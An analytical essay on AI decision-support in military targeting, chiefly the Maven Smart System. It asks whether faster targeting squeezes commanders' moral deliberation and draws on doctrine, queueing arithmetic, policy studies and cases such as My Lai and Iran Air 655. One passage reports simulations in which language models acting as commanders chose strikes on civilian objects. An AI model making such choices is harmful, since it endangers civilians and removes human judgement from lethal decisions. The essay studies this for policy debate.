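# Decision speed and moral judgement in AI-assisted military command

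## How strikes are decided and where AI saves time

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Much of this is desk work. Staff search images and intercepted signals for possible targets, build a file on each one, match it to a weapon and take it to a commander for approval. Since the late 2010s, armed forces have given more and more of this work to AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action to a person who makes the formal decision. The best known is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform, which the data company Palantir builds.

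*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for a Stockholm peace research institute, describes three functions of AI decision-support software. It can indicate, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommend, by nominating a target or proposing the best course of action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes a target without human intervention. Most of the legal debate has been about those weapons, as *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) points out. The boundary between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without waiting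 for an operator.

Speed is a large part of AI's appeal. Military officers use "tempo" to mean the rate at which a force completes decisions and acts on them, relative to its opponent. For the officer who approves a strike, the relevant measure is decision time, the time between receiving a proposed action and having to approve or refuse it. Some or all of the moral deliberation has to fit into that time. This means weighing whether an attack is right, including who may be harmed, how sure one is, what alternatives exist and whether to wait. A force can raise its tempo without changing decision time, by finding targets sooner or sending orders faster, or it can give the officer less time to decide. Which of these an AI system does depends on the step at which it saves time.

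Three legal duties govern the officer's judgement. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution is the duty to do whatever is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual for applying these duties across the services, leaves the final weighing to a person. Casualty estimates inform the decision, but no commander may make it by a numerical process alone.

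### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that staff have identified and vetted in advance. Analysts compile an electronic folder on each candidate target, containing intelligence, possible aimpoints and legal information. A validation board or similar body then checks the candidate against the law of war, the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when and how a force may fire. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves a prioritised list. In American air operations the whole cycle takes about three days.

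Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that appear, or become urgent, during an operation. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, it may have to be finished in minutes. The legal standard stays the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff might characterise such targets in less detail before the strike. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that compressing the decision cycle raises risk, including to non-combatants, because less time remains for coordination and for choosing the right weapon or angle of attack.

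Many targets fall between planned and dynamic. Planners may prepare an attack on a mobile missile unit weeks ahead without knowing where it will be, then strike when somebody spots it. A building that a board validated as a target on Monday may have civilians sheltering in it by Thursday, so even a planned target needs a fresh check before the strike.

### One launcher, from detection to strike

Suppose a drone camera shows a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked beside a farmhouse. Nobody had planned to attack it that day. American staff would follow six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

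Finding the launcher means noticing it and deciding that it deserves a closer look. Staff may then discard the detection, enter it on the no-strike list (the register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools), pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking, or carry on with it as a potential target. Search used to be the bottleneck. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Maven's computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in pictures, scan drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around possible targets. This saves search time and also turns up things that no human would have looked at, since some drone footage in Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched.

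Fixing the launcher means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Distinction first applies here, because staff must tell a rocket launcher, which is a military objective, from a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes, which is not. Intelligence staff point other sensors at the location, confirm the identification, refine the coordinates and estimate how long the target will stay within reach. Before Maven, they might consult several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, has estimated that about 97 percent of the time went on gathering data and 3 percent on analysing it. Maven saves time on data handling by putting the sources on one map, and at US Central Command in 2024 it drew on 179 of them.

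Tracking keeps sensors on the launcher. If they lose it, the staff may have to fix its position again or search for it again. Software can keep the position up to date, which spares people some of the watching. Somebody still has to notice when the family comes out of the farmhouse, because that changes which precautions are feasible and how much harm to expect.

Most of the judgement happens in the fourth step, confusingly also called "target". Operations staff check that the launcher is a permitted target under the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Specialists work out which weapon would destroy it, and trained and certified personnel estimate the collateral damage. A military lawyer advises, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff want one to be immediately available. The officer with authority to engage then weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and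 approves or refuses the strike. That officer may be the joint force commander, the air commander, or a subordinate such as the chief of the combat operations division in the air operations centre. Decisions on sensitive targets with high expected civilian harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the president. The U.S. Air Force notes that this step can be the longest because it has so many requirements.

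AI shortens the preparation of options. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the user can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. AI could also help estimate collateral damage, but a better or faster estimate does not replace the work of weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual, qualitative judgement that a lawful proportionality decision needs.

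Engaging means sending the order and carrying out the attack. Once a human has approved, Maven can pass the target data and the fire order into the Army's artillery control system, so nobody retypes coordinates. This saves minutes of clerical work and removes a source of error, but it may also remove a pause in which someone might have spotted a mistake. Identification continues up to and during the attack. If it becomes clear that the launcher is no longer a lawful target, the force must cancel or suspend the strike. Assessing means looking at what the weapon did, making a first estimate of the damage and deciding whether to recommend another attack. Software helps by collecting the imagery and reports.

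Most of the time is saved before the commander looks at the file or after the commander has approved it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. That is plausible for a single launcher, but CSIS inferred it from how the system works, and a force at war usually has to deal with more than one.

### Three days of planning

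There is far more time to save in the deliberate process. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) looked for places where AI could help in each stage of the 72-hour air tasking cycle. They set aside the first 12 hours, which are for strategic guidance. The later stages overlap.

| Stage | Hours before the day of strikes | Where AI would save time |
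|---|---|---|
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | One shared database replaces spreadsheets and slides that staff reconcile by hand |
| Matching weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with the next stage | Software gathers data on available weapons, aircraft and crews; experienced people still plan the mission |
| Scheduling aircraft, crews and tankers | 48 to 18, together with the stage above | Software drafts a schedule in minutes; with review, a few hours in place of 12 to 18 |
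| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | Drafting becomes close to a push-button job; what remains is review and approval |

These are projections for a system that nobody has built yet, but they show how little of the three days is spent on moral deliberation. Much of the time goes to finding out which squadron has which bombs, or working out when each aircraft will refuel. Some of the time AI removes therefore protects no one, and slow data handling can itself be dangerous. If new intelligence moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, and a planner elsewhere is working from yesterday's spreadsheet, the result can be a strike on civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a single up-to-date database to prevent that sort of error.

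### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps developed its version of the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and software engineers practised the whole targeting chain, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but later ones did.

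This is a comparison of labour, in which one percent of the people achieved about the same performance, though people often hear it as a hundredfold gain in speed. It does not measure how long anyone looked at each target, how many identifications were wrong, or how a commander weighed civilian harm, and an exercise with practice targets can teach little about the last of these. The two headcounts may also cover different things. The 20 sat in the cell, while the 2,000 were staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted", and at least 21 software and AI companies contributed to the system that the 20 used. Even with generous allowance for these differences, the reduction is very large, and it fits what Cukor said about where the hours used to go.

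Claims about speed itself have less support. According to CSIS, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quotes an anonymous official who credited large language models (the technology behind chatbots) with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Neither figure comes with an explanation of what the official timed, but targeting has clearly become faster. By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licences, and in the war with Iran that year American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

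A force could use the saving to maintain its output with fewer people, or it could keep the same people and spend the spare hours on closer scrutiny. Probasco reports that Army leaders have instead announced that they want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack one.

### Why a faster supply of targets squeezes review

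A staff's review capacity is the number of targets it can examine properly in a given time. Let L be the number of proposed targets that arrive each hour, s the hours a proper review takes, and c the number of reviewers. One reviewer clears 1/s targets an hour, so the team clears c/s. The team keeps up only while L is below c/s, or equivalently, while L × s is below c. Past that point the queue grows for as long as targets keep coming at the same rate.

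Five reviewers who need 20 minutes for each target can clear at most 15 targets an hour. If AI-assisted preparation delivers 100 an hour, the arrival rate times the review time in hours (L × s) is about 33, while the number of reviewers (c) is still five.

The command can let targets wait, but the backlog then grows by 85 an hour. A target that arrives at the end of the first hour joins a line that will take five hours and 40 minutes to clear, and a mobile launcher will have driven off long before then. Alternatively, the command can expand the team to at least 34 reviewers. Because targets come in bursts and some reviews run long, a team of 34 would still leave each target waiting about 25 minutes on average under standard queueing assumptions (random arrivals, and review times that vary widely around the average). If the command does neither and still wants every target reviewed, the average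 review has to fall below three minutes, because five people have a total of 300 minutes each hour to review 100 targets. The growing queue is enough to make reviewers shorten their reviews, even if nobody orders them to.

One objection is that a 20-minute review is not 20 minutes of thought. Suppose that 12 of those minutes go on opening files and calling other units. If AI removes all 12, five reviewers can clear 37 targets an hour without deliberating any less. This is the best case for the technology, and Cukor's percentages suggest that the room for such gains was once enormous. Taken literally, they imply that if software removed all of the 97 percent, each analyst could finish about 33 times as many analyses with no less thought on each. But the commander who received them would still need as long as before to weigh each one. In the five-reviewer case, 100 targets an hour would still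 be nearly three times what the team could handle. Whether judgement suffers depends on whether the flow of proposals grows faster than the capacity to review them.

Capacity was already a constraint before Maven spread. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept vetting by the wider intelligence agencies optional, reasoning that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the high-risk cases that need it most. If a cell of 20 people made all of the 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for, and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 334 people. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the Army's aim concerns firing units in general and many dismissals take only a glance.

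Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are among the analysts most enthusiastic about these systems, also caution that AI does not speed up every step equally. They say leaders impressed by how fast it moves information may underestimate the people and time that judgement calls still need. CSET has likewise warned organisations against hasty or under-resourced decisions based on a false picture of what AI can do.

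### Attention, information and the authority to refuse

A reviewer needs attention as well as time. An officer who has ten minutes to review a strike on a launcher but is also following four other strikes cannot give it ten minutes of attention. The usual advice for saving time makes this more likely. The U.S. Air Force recommends that staff work on the steps of dynamic targeting simultaneously where they can, and that one team ideally handle all the dynamic targets, so that information flows freely. Both recommendations are sensible, but they give the same people more to follow at once. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a newsletter from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, describes the risk of judgement becoming procedural when recommendations come faster than people can question them.

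Extra time also does little for a reviewer who has the wrong information. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. Harm follows when the user accepts a false output and acts on it. If the system has labelled the farm truck a launcher, another ten minutes with the same labelled image may only make the officer more confident. Extra time helps if the officer uses it to consult a second source, such as a different sensor or someone who knows the area. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will do less of this checking as the systems improve, assuming that the software has already cross-checked everything.

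The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe intelligence vetting as a way to clarify the risk and uncertainty in a target, and state that the agencies' responses do not restrict a commander's authority to attack it. An analyst who has an hour to spare and seriously doubts a target can therefore record that doubt but cannot stop the strike. The officer who can stop it may have had the file for three minutes, and has to weigh the danger to the people in the farmhouse against the chance that the launcher will fire or get away.

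## Arguments for speed and arguments for deliberation

A commander with three minutes to decide on a strike has little time to weigh the lives of a family in a farmhouse, but if the commander takes longer, a launcher may fire and kill another family elsewhere. Soldiers, philosophers and policy researchers disagree about which danger should worry a commander more and how AI affects each. Some think that speed wins battles and can save lives. Others believe that faster targeting weakens the judgement of the people who approve strikes. A third, more hopeful group expects software to give those people more time, and a fourth thinks that the time available matters less than the rules, rewards and staffing that commanders set.

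### The case for speed

Military thinking about tempo owes much to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a briefing by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, which officers call the OODA loop. He began with air combat, where the pilot whose aircraft could gain and lose energy faster was able to pick engagements and to change manoeuvre before the other pilot had adjusted.

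Boyd then extended the idea to whole armies, using the German attack on France in 1940 as an example. The side that completes its loop faster keeps changing the situation that its enemy is trying to understand. The enemy acts on an outdated picture, over-reacts to one threat, under-reacts to the next and falls into confusion. Boyd wanted commanders both to speed up their own loop and to slow the enemy's by distorting what it could observe. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recounts how the loop shaped several generations of US doctrine.

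Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a similar argument during the war with Iran. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports on a video of 11 March 2026 in which he said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He said that processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, could now take seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name the systems or say how long humans took to make those final decisions.

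The moral argument for speed rests on three claims: a launcher destroyed before it fires kills nobody, a commander with more and better-sorted information makes fewer mistakes, and a person still makes the decision and remains answerable for it. If these are true, a force that could act sooner and chooses not to is accepting deaths it could have prevented. Boyd adds a reason from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who held that it is best to subdue the enemy without fighting and, failing that, to avoid a long war. If speed makes an army collapse in a week, fewer people may die than in a year of attrition.

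Supporters of speed can point to the fall in Iranian attacks. Ten days into the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. But American forces had struck more than 5,000 targets by then, and the percentages don't show how much of the decline came from the speed of the strikes, let alone from the use of AI.

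Much of the moral case depends on a human making the decision. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Under that distinction, an officer still gives the order, but may do so without having thought about it.

### When an opponent's speed matters

Boyd's reasoning fits a duel, such as missile defence, in which each side reacts to the other and the slower one dies. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, accepts that machines may have to act faster than humans in missile defence and against drone swarms. Talbert otherwise criticises speed for its own sake, and wants to keep human judgement in deliberate and strategic strikes, where mistakes about legality or escalation do the most harm.

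The launcher beside the farmhouse falls somewhere in between. Its crew may fire or drive away, so the enemy's speed does limit how long the officer can wait. But a headquarters building will be in the same place tomorrow, and the officer doesn't need to bomb it before the people inside make their next decision.

Someone who favours speed could reply that striking many fixed targets quickly has a combined effect, because an enemy can reorganise if it loses 1,000 of them over a month but not if it loses them in a day. This is a good reason to speed up a campaign but a weak reason to rush any particular strike, because a force that holds back the ten most doubtful of 1,000 targets for another day of checking still hits 99 percent of them on schedule.

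Speed can also hurt the side that has it. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that when a force has misread its information, faster processing may only hasten a bad decision. *Speed versus Quickness*, from a blog on Boyd's ideas, describes an army that spends months convincing another that it will attack in a certain place, then attacks elsewhere. Because the deceived army has the faster loop, it rushes in the wrong direction sooner than a slower one would. Talbert cites sketchy public reports of a similar outcome in Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where one side aimed its strikes at decoys and lost about half its force.

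For Boyd, rapidity included knowing when to slow down, according to Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to Boyd's published slides. Paul Tremblay, a Marine Corps major, complains in *Shaping and Adapting* that military training has drifted towards absolute speed, when Boyd cared about effectiveness and speed relative to the opponent. Boyd's 1995 sketch of the loop puts orientation at the centre. According to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, culture, previous experience and new information all feed into orientation, and one path runs from there directly to action, skipping the explicit decision. People with enough practice see what to do. If so, much of a commander's moral judgement must already be in place before the file arrives, and how the commander acquired it matters a good deal.

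### How compression might damage judgement

Critics of speed make at least three arguments, about what moral thinking is, which options reach the commander, and how judgement changes over a career.

Elke Schwarz's *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) makes the most sweeping argument for deliberation. Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to treating moral decisions as calculations. Armed forces turn permissible civilian deaths into an estimate of collateral damage, much as the trolley problem (in which one chooses whether a runaway trolley kills five people or one) turns ethics into a puzzle with fixed answers. For Schwarz, ethics is an open-ended practice among people who are vulnerable to one another. The officer must be free to ask why this farmhouse, why today and what will follow, and must feel the weight of the answer. This takes time and room for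 doubt, whereas AI systems work best on closed problems, which they process quickly and in bulk. Schwarz concludes that AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* includes the charge that militaries "sacrifice a more rigorous deliberative process in the interest of speed and scale".

The conclusion goes further than the premises. They give good reason to think that nobody can deliberate properly in a few seconds, but software that reconciles two spreadsheets overnight does not stop a commander from deliberating over the result in the morning. Schwarz's second objection is that a system that marks a person as a target turns that person into an object on a screen. The history of mass violence suggests that people restrain themselves less towards those they have dehumanised. More time would not solve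 this problem, because an officer could look at the screen for an hour and still not see the target as a human being.

Staffs were estimating collateral damage with simple computer tools well before the current systems, so Schwarz's complaint is partly about modern targeting in general. Schwarz seems to accept that. A later essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026), proposes that people stop asking how to make weapons legally compliant and ask instead whether their present conduct leads to a more violent future.

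Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, armed forces ensure meaningful human control. This standard requires people to have enough understanding, time and authority to govern a use of force, not just formally approve it. For Human Rights Watch, this includes keeping speed and scale within what users can mentally handle.

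Talbert is concerned less with how much time a commander has than with which options the software shows. The software searches the imagery, promotes whatever it scores highly and drops the rest. Suppose an aircraft is running low on fuel and the screen shows one highlighted building, which the commander can only approve or reject. There may have been a second candidate, a reason to doubt the first, or a case for doing nothing that night, but the commander was not shown any of this. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with automation bias can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight, whereas an officer in the triage trap never sees them. Advice to be more sceptical therefore does not help much in the triage trap.

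Talbert saw a small example of this in a training exercise, while playing on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a role-player, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with their head lowered. The system ranked that camera's footage below better matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the recording by hand and recognised them by their uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and without the other sensor nobody would have had a reason to check the recording.

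Commanders have always relied on others to filter information. The general in charge in 2003 saw only what a staff of 2,000 chose to pass on. But a general can ask a staff officer what they left out and why, and among 2,000 people somebody usually disagrees. Designers could build software that shows the options it rejected, which would answer much of the objection.

Until they do, a good deal depends on which software a force buys. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the military actions. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, and they acted as commanders rather than advising an officer. Even so, two systems given the same crises can propose very different amounts of harm before any human reviews the proposals.

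The argument about careers comes from virtue ethics. In the 2010s, the philosopher Shannon Vallor brought the term "moral deskilling" into the debate on military technology to describe the loss of moral skill in people who no longer get to practise it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, develop the idea from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Aristotle's practical wisdom, or phronesis, is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. People acquire it through practice, as they become brave by acting bravely. Habits form whether or not anyone intends them to, so an officer who approves 500 recommendations without examining them is forming a habit of doing so. Another risk is weakness of will, which Aristotle called akrasia. An officer may know that a file deserves a second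 look and still give the quick answer.

On this view, judgement can decay even if each of the 500 recommendations was better than what the officer would have chosen, so evidence that AI is accurate does not refute the view. But there is also little evidence for it from war, and Ringquist and Thompson decline to say whether Israeli officers in Gaza lost any skill. If AI advice spares civilians, a commander can hardly refuse it and let more of them die to stay in practice. Officers therefore have to practise elsewhere, and the two instructors recommend teaching staff work both with and without AI. They add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks the virtue of prudence.

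### How software could create time

Faster preparation can give an officer more time to decide whether to strike a launcher. Let W be the time until the launcher fires or leaves, P the time staff need to prepare the file, and E the time the weapon needs to arrive. The officer has at most D = W − P − E to decide. If the launcher will stay for 45 minutes, the file takes 30 and the weapon takes 10, the officer has five minutes. Cutting preparation to five minutes gives the officer 30, without requiring an earlier strike.

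Software might also show that W is longer than people feared. The commander in Talbert's example feels rushed because the aircraft is nearly out of fuel. If the screen also showed another aircraft nearby with two hours of fuel, the deadline would disappear. Officers use the phrase "tactical patience" for holding fire while a situation becomes clearer, and the Red Cross has discussed it as a way to reduce civilian casualties. At the farmhouse it might mean watching until the family has driven off. A force that can aim and fire quickly can wait longer before deciding and still hit the target.

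The same holds for planned strikes. CSET suggests that AI would let the US military reconsider its 72-hour air tasking cycle. Planners could use any time saved to start later, with more recent intelligence.

The case also applies to decisions to go to war. A few leaders and their military advisers make these decisions, and they may have days to decide but be too tired to think clearly. The advisers who met in the White House on 12 September 2001 were badly short of sleep. Software could rank military options against terrain, weather and available forces, draw diagrams that help a general picture the likely course of a campaign, and use a wearable sensor to warn a general who is too tired to judge well. Somebody would still have to weigh these possible benefits against the risks. One risk resembles the triage trap, since ranking options for tired people is a way of deciding what they will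 consider.

However, a shortage of time also narrows options. A 2023 US Army planning handbook allows a commander who is extremely short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action. Software that can draft five in the same time would widen the choice. The commander who asks for a single plan at least knows that the others are missing, while the officer looking at the bright box may not.

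All of this assumes that the software has taken over only clerical work. Drinkall points out that systems that propose courses of action affect the decision itself. If drawing up those proposals was part of thinking the decision through, then some of the 25 minutes saved at the farmhouse came from cutting deliberation.

It also assumes that the officer keeps the time the software saves. If six files like the launcher's arrive at once, each gets five minutes, the same as before the software was introduced. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the London defence think tank RUSI, on commanders "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". The Army's hope for 1,000 decisions an hour suggests the same pressure.

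Matthias Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, expects pressure to work quickly to come from colleagues as well as from above. Once a staff has seen how fast the system can work, that pace becomes normal. Anyone who wants to stop and check a result then delays everyone else, and may face peer pressure or even bullying. Klaus calls this acceleration pressure. It is a forecast rather than a finding, though similar pressure is familiar from office work. The time saved could be used for deliberation, but few of the people who decide how to use it have promised that it will be.

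### Rules, rewards and staff

If commanders choose how to use the time they have, that choice may deserve more attention than the amount of time. Two headquarters might have the same software and ten minutes for each decision. One requires two independent sources before a strike, lets a junior analyst halt it, and has a lawyer and a civilian-harm specialist in the room. The other accepts one source, counts strikes in its performance reports and has let its specialists go. The second would probably cause more harm. On this view, giving it more time would do little to reduce that harm, and the first could decide faster without necessarily making much worse decisions.

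Few people hold this position without qualification. Talbert comes close, arguing that no interface can preserve judgement in an institution that punishes people for exercising it. Talbert also argues that existing performance measures reward momentum and never deliberation. CIGI likewise blames incentives that favour speed, but it says reviewers need time as well as training, authority and institutional support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wants European governments to build deliberation into military AI before they field it, rather than after it has done harm.

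US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said he wants "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Newcastle University (2026) published a commentary arguing that the Trump administration has almost completely dismantled a system for avoiding civilian casualties that took more than a decade to build, and has sidelined or fired lawyers who advised on targeting. Al Jazeera cites a report by The Intercept that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine, while using AI tools to speed up assessments of civilian harm.

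Cooper put it differently in a message to commanders, writing that a force faithful to the law is "more lethal, not less" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). His spokesman called the message a general reminder. Three months after praising AI's speed, Cooper was also telling his officers that restraint helps them win. An officer using AI who hears both Cooper and Hegseth has to judge which of them will matter more for their career, which doesn't depend on the software.

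The weakness of this position is that much of the effect of its causes comes from reducing the time spent on each decision. A force that dismisses reviewers leaves fewer minutes for each target, and one that rewards output encourages people to use less of the time they have. The position is a real alternative to the worry about compression only if it means that rules and staffing would still account for most of the difference between two units whose officers had equally long to decide.

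### What each position predicts

| Position | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is necessary and can save lives | Forces that shorten the path from detection to strike prevent more enemy attacks and harm no more civilians per strike | Wrong identifications per strike increase as the path gets shorter |
| Compression damages judgement | With the same rules and information, people who have less time miss more warning signs and approve more bad strikes | People given a fraction of the time decide just as well |
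| AI can create time | Once the software arrives, officers spend longer on each target and postpone or cancel more strikes | Time per target stays flat or falls while the number of targets grows |
| Rules, rewards and staffing matter more | Units with equal decision time cause different amounts of harm when their rules or staffing differ | Harm tracks decision time even where rules and staffing are alike |

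Critics of compressed decision times disagree about how compression does harm, so their claims need more specific tests. If Talbert is right, extra minutes will improve decisions very little until the screen also shows alternatives. If Ringquist and Thompson are right, officers who have worked with AI for years will do worse without it than their predecessors did, even if they do better with it. Schwarz's view is the hardest to test, since an officer might refuse the right strikes and still not have seen the people on the screen as human.

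Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of decision time in a real war, because the same government may buy new software, loosen its rules and dismiss its lawyers within a few months. A rise in civilian deaths afterwards would fit more than one row of the table. An experimenter can vary the time allowed for a decision and hold everything else constant, but the participants know that nobody will die. The most useful field record would be a log of when each file reached the officer, how long it stayed open, which alternatives were on the screen and whether the officer refused.

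## Past killings of civilians and friendly forces under time pressure

Armed forces rarely publish logs of that kind, but after a disaster an official inquiry sometimes reconstructs one, occasionally to the second. Readers can then see how long an officer had, why there was no more time, and what the officer could have checked. Such records exist mainly for attacks made by mistake. Time pressure explains much less about deliberate killings, which include some of the worst in war.

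### Atrocities and mistaken attacks

In an atrocity, attackers knowingly kill people they are not allowed to kill, whereas in a mistaken attack they wrongly believe that the target is lawful. Some cases fall between the two, because the attackers have good reason to doubt that the target is lawful but prefer not to find out. Extra time can correct a false belief if someone uses it to test that belief, but it does little to prevent an atrocity.

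American soldiers from Charlie Company entered the South Vietnamese village of My Lai on the morning of 16 March 1968. Their officers had told them to expect a Viet Cong battalion, but they found women, children and old men, and met no resistance. Over several hours they killed 347 people by the US Army's count, or 504 by the Vietnamese count. The soldiers were frightened and had recently lost friends to mines, but they were not working to a deadline. The Army's inquiry, under Lieutenant General William Peers, blamed poor leadership, the plans and orders for the operation, weak training in the laws of war and contempt for the Vietnamese, among other things.

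Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation at My Lai, had less time to decide than the soldiers did. He saw bodies but no enemy, and landed between a group of soldiers and some villagers sheltering in a bunker. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and called in other helicopters to fly about ten people out. He decided within minutes because he recognised what he was seeing. Faster targeting software might make an atrocity easier to carry out by finding more victims sooner, but the soldiers at My Lai would not have learned anything new by pausing longer before each shot.

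### Deadlines set by a radar screen

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the ship's radar picked up the plane 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes and five seconds later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to shoot it down, and his missiles killed all 290 people on board. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than one minute to decide.

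The plane was closing at five or six miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to fire before it came within range to attack and before it was too close for his own missiles. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away, but he held off at that point because his ship was detecting no radar signals from it. He fired when it was about ten miles away.

The urgency came from the belief that the plane was a fighter, which rested largely on a single transponder reading. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, and some codes are only for military use. A sailor queried the airliner as it took off, then left the query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military code came back, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the sailor reported that the plane was an F-14.

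Several signs suggested that the plane was not attacking. Consoles on the Vincennes showed that the airliner was climbing steadily. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged the plane no threat. Somebody on the Vincennes checked the timetable of civilian flights but missed this one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

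Less than a minute before Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Looking would have taken a second or two, so the short deadline cannot fully explain the mistake. A gun had also jammed, the ship had turned hard at 30 knots, and people were shouting. Navy doctors suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously altered the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

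Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found no negligence and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist nevertheless gave the adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the crew had classed the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile" from the start. He argued that the captain had to treat the plane as he would a fighter as long as it might be hostile. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude would not have saved the airliner. The rule that an unknown aircraft counts as an enemy until proven otherwise did as much damage as the short deadline, because it made any remaining uncertainty about the plane a reason to fire.

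The ship also created part of the pressure itself by pursuing the gunboats into Iranian waters. The crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters, but Crowe conceded in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

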